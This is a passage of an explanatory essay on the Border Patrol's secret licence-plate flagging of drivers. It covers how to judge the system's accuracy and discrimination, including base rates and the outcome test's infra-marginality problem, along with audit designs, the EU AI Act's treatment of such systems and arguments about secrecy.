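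If 100 out of a million drivers were smuggling, and the algorithm flagged 90 of them and 1 percent of the other drivers, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged drivers would be smugglers. To reach the former agent's 85 percent, the algorithm could wrongly flag only about 16 of the 999,900 drivers who weren't smuggling.

He may have been describing stops he chose after checking other information, which would make the figure more plausible. He may also have counted cash seizures as successes. Prosecutors tried to seize Gutierrez Lugo's cash and vehicle as contraband, so an agency that recorded the result on the day of the stop might have counted that stop as correct.

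After searching Schott's truck, Babb told him that "nine times out of ten, this is what happens", according to the Institute for Justice's *Texas Sheriff’s Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search*. The institute, which represented Schott, takes this to mean that most searches find nothing. But Babb was talking to an annoyed driver, not reporting statistics, and he didn't limit the remark to drivers the Border Patrol had flagged.

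Even the Border Patrol probably doesn't know how many smugglers its system misses. Police rarely search drivers nobody suspects, so when the system misses a smuggler because his route looks ordinary, there is usually no record of the mistake. An agent who learns from his own stops can also create a feedback loop like PredPol's, because he finds smugglers only among the kinds of drivers he stops.

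Anyone who studies police data would miss the flags, because the stops appear under their stated reasons. A researcher would find Schott's stop among the lane violations and Olson's among the obstructed plates. Babb testified that when another agency had tipped him off, he usually wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports, a phrase that doesn't identify the agency or its reasons.

Search records may also be wrong. According to a trial account quoted by Charles, deputies later reported finding traces of drugs in Schott's truck, although their body cameras showed no such evidence. An auditor who relied on the written reports would have counted this false alarm as a success.

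### The outcome test and how it can mislead

Suppose a court made the Border Patrol release the result of every search that followed a flag, along with each driver's ethnic group. An auditor looking for discrimination would probably begin with the outcome test, which compares how often searches of different groups find contraband. If searches of Latino drivers found it much less often than searches of white drivers, agents would seem to be searching Latino drivers on weaker evidence.

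But the result also depends on how risk is spread within each group. Here are two hypothetical groups of 200 flagged drivers, sorted by each driver's true chance of carrying contraband.

| Chance of carrying contraband | Drivers in Group A | Drivers in Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 0 | 100 |
| 40% | 100 | 0 |

If agents search everyone with at least a 10 percent chance of carrying contraband, they search all 400 drivers. In Group A they find contraband in 50 cars (10 + 40), a success rate of 25 percent. In Group B they find it in 35 (10 + 25), or 17.5 percent. The outcome test would suggest discrimination against Group B, although agents applied the same standard to both groups.

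Now suppose agents do discriminate against Group A. They still search its drivers when the chance of finding contraband is 10 percent, but search Group B's drivers only when the chance is 20 percent or more. They find contraband in 50 of 200 cars in Group A and 25 of 100 in Group B. Both success rates are 25 percent, so the test does not detect the discrimination. Yet agents have searched 100 drivers in Group A while leaving alone 100 drivers in Group B who were just as likely to be carrying contraband.

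The outcome test goes wrong because it averages over everyone searched, including drivers who far exceed the agents' standard for suspicion. Only the least suspicious people whom agents still search reveal that standard. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Northpointe's comparison of precision for black and white defendants was also an outcome test, though Broward County's threshold was at least known and the same for everyone.

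An auditor who had each driver's score from the time of the flag could compare drivers just above the threshold in each group. If the scores aren't available, the auditor can use a statistical model to estimate the standard applied to each group from its search and success rates, but this requires assumptions about how risk is distributed. A large gap in success rates can't prove discrimination by itself, but it is a good reason to investigate.

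### Better comparisons and the data they need

Random searches would show how often police would find contraband without the flags, and even a small sample would help. If officers searched 300 random cars and found nothing, the true rate on that road would probably be below 1 percent, so a 10 percent success rate among flagged drivers would be well above chance. Estimating how many smugglers the system misses would take far more searches. If 1 in 10,000 drivers were smuggling, officers would have to search 100,000 cars to find about ten smugglers.

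American law mostly rules out searching a random sample of drivers inside the country. Police need grounds to suspect a violation before they stop a driver, and the Supreme Court held in 2000 that they can't set up checkpoints to look for drugs. At official border crossings, officers can carry out routine vehicle searches without suspicion. CBP could search a random sample there, though people crossing the border may differ from people driving past San Antonio.

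If the Border Patrol logged every flag, an auditor could make a similar comparison without any extra searches. Texas police carried out searches in 379,680 stops in 2022, according to the Institute for Justice, and found contraband less than half of the time. Those figures cover all agencies and don't separate out flagged drivers. With the log, an auditor could leave out the stops that followed a tip and check which of the remaining cars the system had flagged.

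Suppose 1,000 of those cars had been flagged and police found contraband in 40 percent of them, the same share as in unflagged cars. The flags would seem to add nothing to what officers already noticed. The auditor could also count the smugglers the system missed. The audit would need a complete log of flags with times, including flags nobody acted on, and police records with plate numbers. The results would apply only to the kinds of drivers police decide to search, who aren't typical of drivers in general.

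Lawsuits can force an agency to hand over records, but they depend on unusual plaintiffs. Schott had a dashcam recording that contradicted the deputies and a charity to represent him. He waited more than three years for a verdict, and the jury awarded him $76. His lawyers recovered some of the group-chat messages that Babb had deleted from his phone. In another case, a judge could let only the lawyers and their experts see the criteria and the log.

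Criminal cases are also hard to learn from. Reason's *Was It a Coincidental Traffic Stop or AI-Powered Surveillance?* (2026) describes a stop in Nebraska in which deputies found more than 400 pounds of marijuana. The driver's lawyers raised licence-plate data at his trial, but nobody has shown that the Border Patrol was involved. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the agency had even proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details about its hidden cameras. Some of its successes may therefore never appear in court records, and innocent drivers like Schott rarely sue.

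A researcher could use public records requests to roughly estimate the success rate of tips in one county, by matching every tip in a group chat to a stop and counting how many searches found something. The researcher would need the whole chat, unredacted license plates and the police reports. At least one participant in the chats that Tau and Burke obtained had switched on automatic deletion, and CBP told local governments in Arizona and Texas to withhold records. If officers were more likely to delete failed tips than successful ones, the estimate would be too high.

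### What European law would demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. EU law defines profiling as the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, including a person's "location or movements". A police system that flagged drivers for their routes alone might therefore well fall under the ban.

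The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. An overnight trip to a border town isn't such a fact. But a police force could argue that an agent's review means the decision doesn't rest solely on profiling. It could also cite the Act's preamble, which says the ban doesn't cover tools that predict where drugs or illegal goods are likely to be, for example from known trafficking routes. That argument seems weak when the system follows individual cars for weeks and police then question the drivers.

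The Act doesn't count software as AI if it only carries out rules written entirely by people. If agents wrote a list such as "rental car, back road, home within a day", the software might fall outside the Act, though European data protection law would still apply. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, but that exemption shouldn't cover ordinary drug searches by police.

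A system outside the ban would probably count as high-risk, because the Act classifies most AI used to profile people in criminal investigations that way. Its developer would have to test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance and state its accuracy in the instructions given to the police. If the system kept learning in use, the developer would also have to limit feedback loops. An agent who adjusted the criteria by hand after each batch of stops could create such a loop without triggering that duty.

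Outsiders would still see little of this. Developers of police prediction tools can usually assess their own compliance. The Act requires them to register high-risk systems in an EU database, but the public can't see the entries for policing and border control. National supervisors can examine the documentation and data, and in some circumstances the source code.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the Parliament and member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. A European force with a system like the Border Patrol's would therefore have to obey the ban now, but the Act wouldn't yet require it to measure how often its flags were wrong.

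### The case for secrecy

CBP argued in Texas that releasing records would help people avoid detection and put officers at risk. The argument has some merit. If smugglers knew that the system flagged anyone who left the border region within 24 hours, they could stay for 30 hours. They could also take roads without cameras. The system would then increasingly flag people who had no reason to change their habits.

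Smugglers can learn some of this anyway. An organisation that sends many drivers can vary their routes and see which drivers police stop, whereas an innocent driver has only one puzzling stop to go on. Journalists have also published several of the criteria. The details still secret, such as exact cut-offs and camera locations, may be worth protecting. But an agency can protect them and still report how many drivers it flagged, how many police searched and how many were carrying something illegal, because those totals wouldn't help a smuggler plan a route.

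CBP has refused much broader requests than its argument for secrecy justifies. Gizmodo reports that the agency wouldn't tell 404 Media what financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants for the information. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that Senator Edward Markey wrote to CBP for details of the plate readers soon after the Associated Press investigation. Unlike the company behind COMPAS, CBP can't say that it is protecting a product from competitors.

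An independent body could test the system in confidence. Its staff would need security clearance, the log of flags and query access to any algorithm. They could enter invented trips, such as an oilfield salesman's overnight journey in his own car and the same journey in a rental, and see which ones the system flagged. They could also compare flags with the results of vehicle searches while keeping the criteria secret. Britain plans to give a new body some similar powers over police face recognition.

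Confidential testing won't help much if the agency can ignore the results. British police chiefs privately received the laboratory's findings on face searches, and they went back to the less equal setting a month after changing it. The testers would need to publish the error rates and have the power to suspend a system that performed badly.

Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes treating police trials of new tools as experiments on people. University researchers running such experiments usually need the participants' consent and approval from an ethics board, which weighs the risks against the likely benefits. Drivers can't consent to a secret trial, so the board's judgment would matter even more. The Border Patrol might have to say beforehand what counts as a successful stop, how many innocent drivers it expects police to search, and what results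 would make it end the trial.

Police could reply that they try out new tactics all the time and couldn't work if a board had to approve each one. That is a fair objection to reviewing every change in a patrol route, but a weaker one for a system that watches millions of people, most of whom will never know about it. Tau and Burke report that CBP is due to receive more than $2.7 billion for border surveillance, including adding AI to systems such as the plate readers, so it can still run such trials before it expands the programme.
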